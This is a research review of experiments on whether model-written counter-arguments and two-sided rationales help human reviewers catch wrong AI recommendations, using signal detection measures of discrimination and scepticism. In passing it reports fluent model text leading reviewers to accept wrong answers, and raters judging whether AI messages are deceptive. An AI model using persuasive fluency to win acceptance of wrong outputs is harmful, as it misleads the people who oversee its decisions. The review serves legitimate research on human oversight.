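# Language models arguing against their own recommendations to aid human review

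## Why reviewers defer to written reasons, and what a counter-case is meant to change

Language models now draft recommendations for people who decide whether to pay a benefit, approve a loan or accept a diagnosis. The model usually adds a few paragraphs of reasons. The reviewer is the person who reads these reasons and makes or approves the final decision. This arrangement depends on the reviewer noticing when the model is wrong, which reviewers often fail to do. One proposed remedy is to have the model, or a second model, also write a counter-case, which is an argument for the opposite decision or against the recommendation. The hope is that reading it will help reviewers find errors, but it might just make them harder to convince even when the recommendation is right, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

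In an invented case, a woman with a spinal condition claims a mobility benefit. People qualify for it if they cannot walk 50 metres repeatedly and safely. The model recommends refusing her claim.

| One-sided rationale, for refusal | Counter-case, against refusal |
|---|---|
| In March the claimant's physiotherapist recorded a walk of 200 metres without a stop. The claimant also drives herself to a part-time job twice a week. Both facts conflict with her statement that she cannot manage 50 metres, so she does not meet the mobility criterion. | The claimant walked the 200 metres once, on a treadmill with handrails, after taking a painkiller. According to the same note, she then lay down for an hour. The rule concerns walking 50 metres repeatedly and safely, and driving to work has no bearing on that. |

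A one-sided rationale argues only for the option the model recommends. Every fact in the left-hand column is true, and a reviewer who read nothing else would probably refuse the claim. But the rationale omits information that the reviewer can't see without opening the file. The counter-case directs the reviewer to a specific line in one document.

But a model can write a counter-case like the one in the right-hand column against almost any refusal, including a correct one. If the painkiller were an ordinary daily dose and the clinic asked every patient to lie down after the test, the counter-case would read just as well.

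### Why written reasons win acceptance

Fluency is the usual explanation for why reviewers defer to written reasons. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), persuasive model-written text can lead people to accept wrong outputs, and few people inspect the evidence when a system links to it.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested what a written explanation adds to a prediction. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a set income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations made people follow the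 prediction more often but did not change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise agreement further, so a neutral explanation seems to be enough to make people defer more.

An older account puts less weight on prose and more on effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats accepting a wrong recommendation as the result of a choice between strategies. The reviewer can engage with the task, which takes time and thought, or rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort but sometimes produces an error. In the benefit case, engaging means finding the physiotherapist's note, reading it all and comparing it with the rule. If checking the rationale takes about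 as much work as deciding the claim from scratch, many reviewers will do neither.

The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants chose the true exit out of four, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the hardest mazes, highlighting the suggested path made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, because they could see where the path crossed a wall. In easy and medium mazes, the highlighting made no detectable difference. When the researchers gave the path in words instead ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory condition, 15 participants saw the path change colour once it had crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also helped. A list of directions is a poor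 stand-in for an argument about a benefit claim, but in both cases an explanation should protect the reviewer when it makes an error easier to find.

Written explanations do sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. With only the model's answer, participants agreed with 62.5% of right answers and corrected 27.5% of wrong ones. With a model-written explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, which still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. The explanations may have helped because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, whereas a table of a student's study hours and absences doesn't contain enough to settle whether he passed.

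Effort probably doesn't fully explain why people defer, because people with AI advice also rarely say "I don't know", which takes no effort. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They chose six questions that their model nearly always got wrong. The questions were about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. A replication with pre-recorded model answers gave 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared on screen unasked, the figures were 35% and 1%.

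People with AI answered less accurately but were more confident. With no money at stake, they got 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale with AI. The researchers then paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. People sought advice less often and answered more accurately, but those with AI still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment where the payments had their clearest effect, people with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

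The model had instructions to answer briefly, so these experiments show more about how answers influence people than about how reasons do. Because the advice was almost always wrong, they also cannot show how well people would have told good advice from bad. They do suggest that a counter-case might restore a reason to pause. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a web search can give people that reason by turning up conflicting sources, whereas a model returns a single decisive answer.

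### Considering the opposite

The psychological idea behind the remedy dates back to *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which proposed that several biases come from a failure to consider possibilities at odds with one's current beliefs. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence about social issues, and another examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, while others received materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. Both methods corrected bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The altered materials are the closest precedent for the counter-case, because they change what people read without trying to change their motives.

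Later work extended the method to overconfidence, hindsight bias and anchoring (the pull of the first number one hears). In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) call the method widely successful and suggest that parole board members try it by stating reasons for the opposite decision. They also list competing explanations of how it works: people may compromise between the two possibilities, become less certain and move toward the middle, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it.

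These accounts should worry anyone who wants to use the method to check a model. Splitting the difference and retreating to the middle both make a person more moderate, whether or not the original belief was correct. That helps when everyone starts out too confident, as in many of the classic studies, but it doesn't help a reviewer identify which refusal is wrong. Judging an outcome by how easy it is to imagine looks even riskier when a language model describes it, because the model can make nearly any outcome easy to picture. Axt and To describe a follow-up study in which the method failed when people found the alternative implausible, but a fluent writer can get around that safeguard by making the alternative seem plausible.

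Reading an objection is also different from thinking of one. Siebert and Siebert, in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compare a technique in which people write at least three counter-arguments with one in which they receive three and then try to think of more. A follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, reports that the ready-made arguments worked better than an older exercise in which people explain every possible hypothesis before they read anything. Supplied arguments can therefore work, but participants in the original study had already learned that the research they had read about was invented. The counter-arguments pushed them away from a claim that had lost its support, whereas a reviewer has not been told that the recommendation is unfounded.

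In an earlier experiment on group decisions, Chiang and colleagues had a language model raise objections. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, proposes extending the idea to explanations of AI predictions. It objects to the growing use of models to turn technical explanations, such as scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction, into smooth prose. It proposes that the model act as a devil's advocate, assigned to argue against a position whatever it believes. In the paper's loan example, a standard tool reports that the applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 more in salary. The devil's advocate would challenge that explanation, offer alternatives, and point out if the system relies too heavily on a feature that tracks demographic bias in its training data. Other prompts tell the model to report unstable predictions or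 to set two disagreeing explanations side by side.

Suh and colleagues ran no experiment and acknowledge that the prompts need testing. They also expect resistance, because people in earlier research rated lowest the designs that best kept them from accepting wrong advice.

### Where the designs differ

Experiments on counter-cases can differ widely, including in who writes the counter-case. If the model that recommended refusal also writes the objection, a single misreading of the physiotherapist's note may introduce errors into both texts. A second model or a colleague might catch the misreading. Reviewers can also write their own objections, which takes the most effort and is closest to the original psychology research.

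Designs also differ in what the counter-case challenges. It can challenge the recommendation (the agency should pay the claim) or the explanation (a treadmill walk is weak evidence). Even if the explanation is weak, refusal may be right for some other reason. A counter-case can even challenge the reviewer's own choice. In one of their prompts, Suh and colleagues ask users who disagree with a prediction to re-examine their own assumptions.

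A two-sided rationale, which puts a case for and a case against side by side, can come with or without a recommendation. A recommendation shows the reviewer which way the model leans, which may sway even experts, but without one the reviewer has to weigh the arguments unaided. Some designs also let the reviewer reply. Asking whether the painkiller was part of the claimant's daily routine could settle the matter in one exchange, though every exchange also gives the model another chance to persuade the reviewer.

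### Measuring discernment separately from scepticism

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Measuring both matters because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation, including the right ones, has an over-reliance rate of zero.

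Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, handles both errors at once. Let *H* be the rate at which a reviewer accepts right recommendations, and *F* the rate at which the same reviewer accepts wrong ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) about −1. One way to picture this is that every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression of soundness, and the right ones give a stronger impression on average. The distance between the two averages is d′, which measures discrimination: how well the reviewer separates right recommendations from wrong ones. At zero, the reviewer accepts both equally often. The point above which the reviewer accepts is the acceptance threshold, and *c* locates it. A negative *c*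 describes someone who accepts readily, and a positive *c* someone who rejects readily.

Some papers, including *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), count caught errors as hits. This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of *c*. The same paper gives the usual correction for observed rates of 0 or 1, which make *z* infinite. It adds one half to the count and one to the total.

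Now suppose the model recommends refusal in 500 benefit claims and is right in 400 of them. The figures below are invented.

| | *H* | *F* | Wrong refusals accepted (of 100) | Right refusals rejected (of 400) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided rationale only | 93% | 69% | 69 | 28 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Counter-case added, reviewer more sceptical | 69% | 31% | 31 | 124 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Counter-case added, reviewer more discerning | 93% | 31% | 31 | 28 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

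In the second row, the reviewer accepts fewer recommendations, both right and wrong, and discrimination is unchanged. Over-reliance falls by more than half, but total errors rise from 97 to 155. The counter-case would look like a success if a study reported only over-reliance.

That could still be worthwhile. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out formally how the best threshold depends on how often the model errs and how bad each kind of mistake is. The sceptical reviewer lets through 38 fewer wrongful refusals but blocks 96 more correct refusals, so the change is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. But an agency that wanted only this shift might get it from a one-line warning, without a counter-case.

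Real interventions have produced the result in the second row. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 participants advice from a language model on LSAT questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. They tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and withholding the direct answer. The interventions reduced over-reliance, but they mostly reduced useful reliance too. The disclaimer did better, but only on the LSAT questions.

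People do not always start out over-relying on AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to switch. A counter-case that made such people even more sceptical of the AI's advice would do harm. The advice in these datasets was a label or a probability with no written case attached, and the switching rates cover only people who had already formed a view.

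### Three possible results

A counter-case could improve discrimination by pointing to something checkable that bears on whether the recommendation is right, like the line about the handrails. Under the cost-benefit account, this is the favourable case, because the reviewer no longer has to search the file for the weak point. The improvement would appear in the data as a higher d′.

A counter-case could instead produce general scepticism, in which case *c* rises and d′ stays the same or even falls. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found something close to this outside the setting of recommendations. People rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale, with model-written arguments for the answer, against it, or both. When people saw both arguments, the effects roughly averaged out. The gap between correct and incorrect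 answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one question set and from 1.9 to 1.5 on the other, mainly because ratings of correct answers fell. People needed little help with these questions to begin with, so the arguments had more room to narrow the gap than to widen it.

Reviewers could instead follow whichever side reads better. Then *H* is the share of right recommendations whose supporting text reads better than the counter-case, and *F* is the same share among wrong recommendations. If the model writes equally well for the right and wrong sides, the two rates match and d′ is zero, however carefully reviewers read. If the correct side tends to read better, d′ rises and reviewers appear to be telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A study that measured only their decisions could not distinguish this from real checking, and the advantage would disappear once a model wrote the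 wrong side equally well.

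## Fact-checkers shown arguments for both answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on two-sided rationales. Eighty crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false, and some of them read an argument for each answer written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the paper gives people's accuracy separately for claims the model got right and claims it got wrong, which is enough to calculate d′ and *c*.

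### Five ways to check a claim

The claims were designed to be hard. *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) collected them through an online game played by Google employees. A player read a Wikipedia page and wrote a true or false statement that was likely to fool other players. The others then saw two statements and had to pick the false one before time ran out, and they lost points for every clue they asked for.

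Si and colleagues drew 200 of these claims, half of them true, that each take at least two sentences of Wikipedia to settle. Each participant judged 20 claims and belonged to one of five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system. The third saw the claim with a one-sided rationale from ChatGPT. The researchers gave ChatGPT the claim and the ten paragraphs, asked whether the claim was true, and told it to explain in a short paragraph. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The fourth group saw both this rationale and the Wikipedia paragraphs.

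The last group read explanations for both answers, which Si and colleagues together call a contrastive explanation. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same paragraphs and claim twice, prompting it once to explain why the claim was true and once to explain why it was false. Participants saw the two explanations side by side, without the verdict that ChatGPT had reached when it was free to choose.

The instructions discouraged everyone from searching the internet, so people who had only ChatGPT's text could check whether it contradicted itself or what they already knew, but they had no source to check it against.

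### What the second argument changed

The table gives each group's accuracy. "Verdict" always means the one in the one-sided rationale, including for groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided rationale | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
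| Paragraphs and one-sided rationale | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided rationale did worse than people who had no help. The two-sided rationale raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right from 87% to 73%. Both differences were statistically significant. Si and colleagues had predicted both, reasoning that people could no longer just adopt the model's answer and would sometimes pick the wrong side.

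The two-sided rationale had no significant advantage over the Wikipedia paragraphs on either set of claims. People spent about 2.5 minutes on each claim with the paragraphs, 1 minute with ChatGPT's one-sided rationale and 2.7 minutes with the two together. The one-sided rationale was therefore faster to use than the paragraphs, with similar overall accuracy (74% compared with 73%).

Adding the paragraphs to a one-sided rationale did not undo the harm of a wrong verdict. On claims with a wrong verdict, people who saw both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

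### How people chose a side

Participants also explained each decision in their own words, and 41.8% of the explanations in the two-sided group compared the strength of the two paragraphs. One person found the refutation "more logically sound", and another thought the supporting paragraph was "trying too hard". These participants went with the side that read better, which works as long as that side is correct.

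GPT-3.5's arguments for the wrong answer were often easy to reject. One true claim stated that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To refute it, the model counted proposals for future missions as visits, then argued that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A reader can reject this refutation without knowing any astronomy.

The argument for the wrong answer could also sound plausible. One false claim said that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in all-time wins among baseball managers, with 2,326. The refuting paragraph correctly said he ranked fifth, but in the supporting paragraph ChatGPT repeated the claim's error as fact and cited Wikipedia as evidence. Some participants believed it. Both paragraphs cited Wikipedia, and participants had no way to open the source and check. The reviewer of the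 benefit claim, by contrast, could have gone back to the physiotherapist's note.

In another 26.9% of the reasons, participants noted that both paragraphs supported the same answer. For example, one false claim concerned "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*. In the supporting paragraph, ChatGPT called the claim true but acknowledged that there was more than one sled, so participants concluded that the claim was false. In several other cases, ChatGPT ignored the prompt and argued for the side it was supposed to oppose.

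People who read only the one-sided rationale used similar slips to spot wrong verdicts. When they correctly rejected one, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

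Much of the checking in this experiment consisted of noticing that ChatGPT had made a bad argument. A model that could argue competently for either answer would not leave those clues, so readers could only compare the strength of the two arguments. Experiments on persuasiveness would have to show whether the stronger argument is usually the one for the correct answer.

### Discernment or scepticism

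Si and colleagues do not report d′ or *c*. The values below are a separate calculation from their group averages. *H* is accuracy where the verdict was right, because agreeing with a right verdict and answering correctly are the same thing. *F* is one minus accuracy where the verdict was wrong. For the one-sided rationale, *H* is 0.87 and *F* is 0.65. For the two-sided rationale, they are 0.73 and 0.44. Then

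$$d'_{\text{one-sided}} = z(0.87) - z(0.65) \approx 1.13 - 0.39 = 0.74$$

$$d'_{\text{two-sided}} = z(0.73) - z(0.44) \approx 0.61 + 0.15 = 0.76$$

The same figures give a *c* of about −0.76 for the one-sided rationale and −0.23 for the two-sided one. Discrimination barely changed, but the acceptance threshold moved much closer to neutral. The sceptical reviewer in the invented benefit figures showed the same pattern, catching more wrong refusals only by rejecting more recommendations overall. The Wikipedia paragraphs give a d′ of about 0.91 and a *c* of −0.35.

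People's confidence fits this interpretation. Those who read only ChatGPT's text, whether it argued one side or both, were less confident in their right answers and their wrong ones than those who had the paragraphs.

But "threshold" doesn't quite fit the two-sided group, because its members had no verdict to accept or reject. Their *c* only reflects how often their answers matched the ones ChatGPT had given to other people. People who saw only the claim could not have been deferring to ChatGPT either, and their *c* was about −0.15, not far from −0.23. Compared with the one-sided display, the two-sided display added a counter-case and removed the verdict, and removing the verdict might account for the whole shift. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that saw both arguments and the verdict.

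The estimate of d′ is also imprecise, because each group had 16 participants and each participant saw only four or five claims on which ChatGPT was wrong. Based on the variation between participants, the change of 0.02 in d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6, so discrimination could have improved by a useful amount or worsened. The change in *c* of about 0.5 is probably real, since its margin of error is roughly ±0.3.

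Published averages allow only something like a d′ calculated from a group's pooled data. *Calculating estimates of sensitivity from group data* (Hautus, 1997) compared the bias of this method with that of calculating d′ for each person and then averaging. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) also notes that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the two sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. That assumption cannot be tested with yes-or-no judgements.

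### How often the model must be wrong

Even if the second argument only makes people more sceptical, that can pay off when the model is wrong often enough. The break-even point follows from the same four accuracies. Let *p* be the share of claims on which the model's verdict is right. Overall accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{one-sided}} = 0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$$

$$A_{\text{two-sided}} = 0.73p + 0.56(1-p)$$

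The two-sided rationale gains 21 percentage points on the claims the model gets wrong and loses 14 points on the claims it gets right. It comes out ahead when

$$0.21(1-p) > 0.14p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{0.21}{0.35} = 0.60$$

ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, well above that point, so a person who accepted every verdict would also have scored 78%. At that rate, the formulas give an overall accuracy of about 76% with the one-sided rationale (close to the 74% that Si and colleagues measured) and 69% with the two-sided one.

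That last figure counts against the view that these participants were too trusting. Berger and colleagues show with a formal model that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, the person does better by leaning toward accepting its advice. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, so it was sensible to lean toward accepting ChatGPT's answers. The two-sided display pushed people toward rejecting them.

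The 60% figure assumes that both kinds of mistake matter equally. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy, the second argument would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict were more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. Someone might well think so in the benefit case, where every wrong recommendation denies money to a person who qualifies for it. A fact-checking model can call true claims false or false claims true, so it is harder to see why its mistakes should count for more than the reviewer's.

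The break-even point is uncertain and would change with the model. With groups of 16, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, and the seven-point deficit at ChatGPT's actual accuracy has a margin of error of about eight points. When ChatGPT judged the claims without the Wikipedia paragraphs, it was right only 59.5% of the time, which is almost exactly break-even. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, the later model GPT-4o was right on 78% of questions from before its training cut-off and 71% from after it. Better models should be right more often, which makes a second argument harder to justify by scepticism alone. They should also argue the wrong side better, which might shrink the 21-point gain.

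### Both arguments with the answer on screen

A more recent experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), included the missing verdict. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each group of 25 people saw the model's answers alone, with an argument that each was correct, with arguments for and against each, or with the model's reasoning in full or in summary. Everyone judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

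| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |

The acceptance rates are from the paper, and the last two columns give d′ and *c*, calculated from those rates. Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided rationale truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They argue that it alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, compared with showing the answer by itself. The summary of the model's reasoning also did both, by smaller amounts, and the full reasoning gave a slightly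 higher d′ than the two-sided rationale.

The most important comparison is between the group shown only the argument for the answer and the group shown arguments for and against it. Adding the counter-case raised d′ by 0.10, well within the noise for groups of this size, and brought *c* about halfway back to zero. This time both groups had the verdict on screen, so its absence cannot explain the shift in *c*. The counter-case itself seems to make people less ready to accept the answer. The result is slightly more encouraging about discrimination than Si and colleagues' was.

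The break-even point is also similar. The counter-case reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and acceptance of right answers by 6.3, so it helps overall if the model is right less than about 64% of the time. Palod and colleagues fixed the model's accuracy at 50%. If the model had been right as often as ChatGPT was on the Wikipedia claims, the one-sided argument would have led to more correct decisions at the same acceptance rates.

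## Raters shown opposed analyses or several candidate answers

Si and colleagues' participants had to judge two arguments mostly by how well each one read, but a reviewer at work can usually look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers who could look things up to check sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. They varied how much of an AI assistant's work each group saw. Seeing only the assistant's sources helped, but seeing two opposed analyses of every sentence did not.

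### Ten versions of one assistant

The sentences came from Gemini's replies to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater judges whether phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out short verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

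Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and did worse than the raters. The main results concern these 280 sentences, because a sensible system would let the assistant decide the easy cases and send the rest to people.

About 72 people took part in each of ten conditions, and nobody took part in more than one. One group had no assistant, and eight groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. The last group, in a condition called "AI Debate", saw two complete outputs, each with its own sources and reasoning. One concluded that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Unlike models in a multi-round debate, the two outputs didn't respond to each other, so the condition amounts to a long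 two-sided rationale.

When the assistant had low confidence in its verdict on a sentence, at least 38% of its runs had reached the opposite verdict. Jain and colleagues showed the best run on each side, as chosen by a scoring model trained on fact-checkers' preferences. Both analyses came from ordinary fact-checking, so the researchers did not have to tell the assistant to argue for a verdict it had rejected. Si and colleagues, by contrast, had ChatGPT write arguments on request.

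| What raters saw | Correct when assistant right | Correct when assistant wrong | Overall | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| One full analysis with verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Two opposed analyses ("Debate") | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

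The last two columns are a separate calculation, using the same method as for Si and colleagues' experiment. The figures marked "about" are not printed in Jain and colleagues' paper but follow from its overall averages and regression results. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which the split between right and wrong verdicts also implies.

### Two analyses cancel out

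Raters who saw a single full analysis did much better than unassisted raters when the assistant was right and much worse when it was wrong. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct, but those who saw the full analysis still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong. By contrast, a financial incentive had helped in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

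Adding the opposing analysis removed both the help and the harm that came from a single analysis, leaving raters in the Debate condition about as accurate as unassisted raters on both kinds of sentence. It also returned the acceptance threshold to its level with no assistant. Discrimination fell from about 1.0 with a single analysis to 0.7 with two, though a drop of that size could be chance. As with Si and colleagues' fact-checkers, the opposing analysis made people less inclined to follow the model without making them noticeably better at spotting its errors.

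Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the two analyses, perhaps because the text was twice as long as in any other condition. But raters with any form of assistance spent longer on each sentence than unassisted raters did, so they probably read at least some of it. They may have read both sides, found neither more convincing, and relied on their own research. Either explanation would lead to the same decisions. The difference would matter little to an agency considering buying such a system, because either way its staff would spend longer on each case and be about as accurate as before.

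The condition might work better if the assistant were trained to argue for both sides, which Jain and colleagues note they had not done. Shorter arguments would also take less effort to read.

### Evidence without a verdict

The group with evidence-only assistance saw search results and quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict. This was the only form of assistance that raised accuracy when the assistant was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) without lowering it when the assistant was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance). Overall, these raters also did significantly better than the Debate group (*p* = .003).

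The Debate group also had search results and quotations, from two runs of the assistant instead of one, along with two sets of reasoning and two verdicts. Yet its accuracy was 8.4 percentage points lower. Either the arguments or the length of the material made its raters less accurate.

Evidence may remain useful even when the verdict is wrong, because the assistant can find the right web page and then misread it. A rater who sees the verdict may adopt the misreading, while one who sees only the quotation may read it correctly. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility. They sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so some of their "wrong" cases may have contained good sources.

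The advantage over no assistance is less certain than the advantage over Debate. Its *p*-value was .023, but the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the unassisted group, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time. A follow-up with 264 people again found high accuracy with evidence only (75.1%), but it was open to people who had already practised the task and had no concurrent unassisted group.

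In a later wave, the researchers drew on the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced, and unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose to 74.1%. Evidence-only assistance now made no detectable difference, while the full analysis with a verdict and a confidence score significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%. These comparisons are less clean than the earlier ones because the wave did not include the Debate condition and people could take part in more than one group. Still, someone who reviews benefit claims every day probably has more in common with these raters than with newcomers. For such a person, the safest conclusion may be that seeing a verdict and confidence score lowers accuracy and seeing only the evidence does not.

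### Lists of possible answers

A model can also indicate uncertainty by listing several answers it rates as likely. This seems like a milder form of counter-case, since it at least shows the reviewer that the recommendation has alternatives.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which 46 people answered questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. They were shown the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Across the 122 questions in the final analysis, accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. The researchers noticed that participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when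 the second was correct.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the first answer from swaying raters. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. For some items, raters judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and for others, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid the model's ranking and confidence. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

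On items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with the list. On items it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so the gains and losses nearly offset each other, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%.

At those rates, the list would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 69% of the time, whereas Si and colleagues' two-sided rationale would improve it only if the model were right less than about 60% of the time. A list of candidates therefore seems to draw people toward the model's answer, as a one-sided rationale does, more than it acts as a counter-case.

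Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran each condition as a separate study and cannot confirm that participants were randomly assigned. The groups may therefore have differed in skill. On the robot items, only 11 people worked unassisted and 21 saw the list.

The lists were also at a disadvantage on factual questions, because Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it wrote the lists. Accuracy on one set of 300 search questions fell by 26.3 points. Without that set, the lists would have raised overall accuracy by about one point. Leaving it out would not have changed the loss on the questions Sonnet got wrong by much, because few of them were in that set.

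### Choosing between two rationales

Two of the datasets almost directly test a two-sided rationale. The question in Liar's Bench is whether a message is deceptive, and in Attune it is which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Each question has only two possible answers, so a list that includes both gives a short case for each, with no recommendation.

Raters did badly at choosing between them. Shi and colleagues looked at items where Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong and the correct answer was also on the list. Among raters who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose the correct one on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Tossing a coin between two answers would have given 50%. (The Attune figure deserves less weight, because "correct" there means matching one user's preference, and raters did not see the earlier conversation.)

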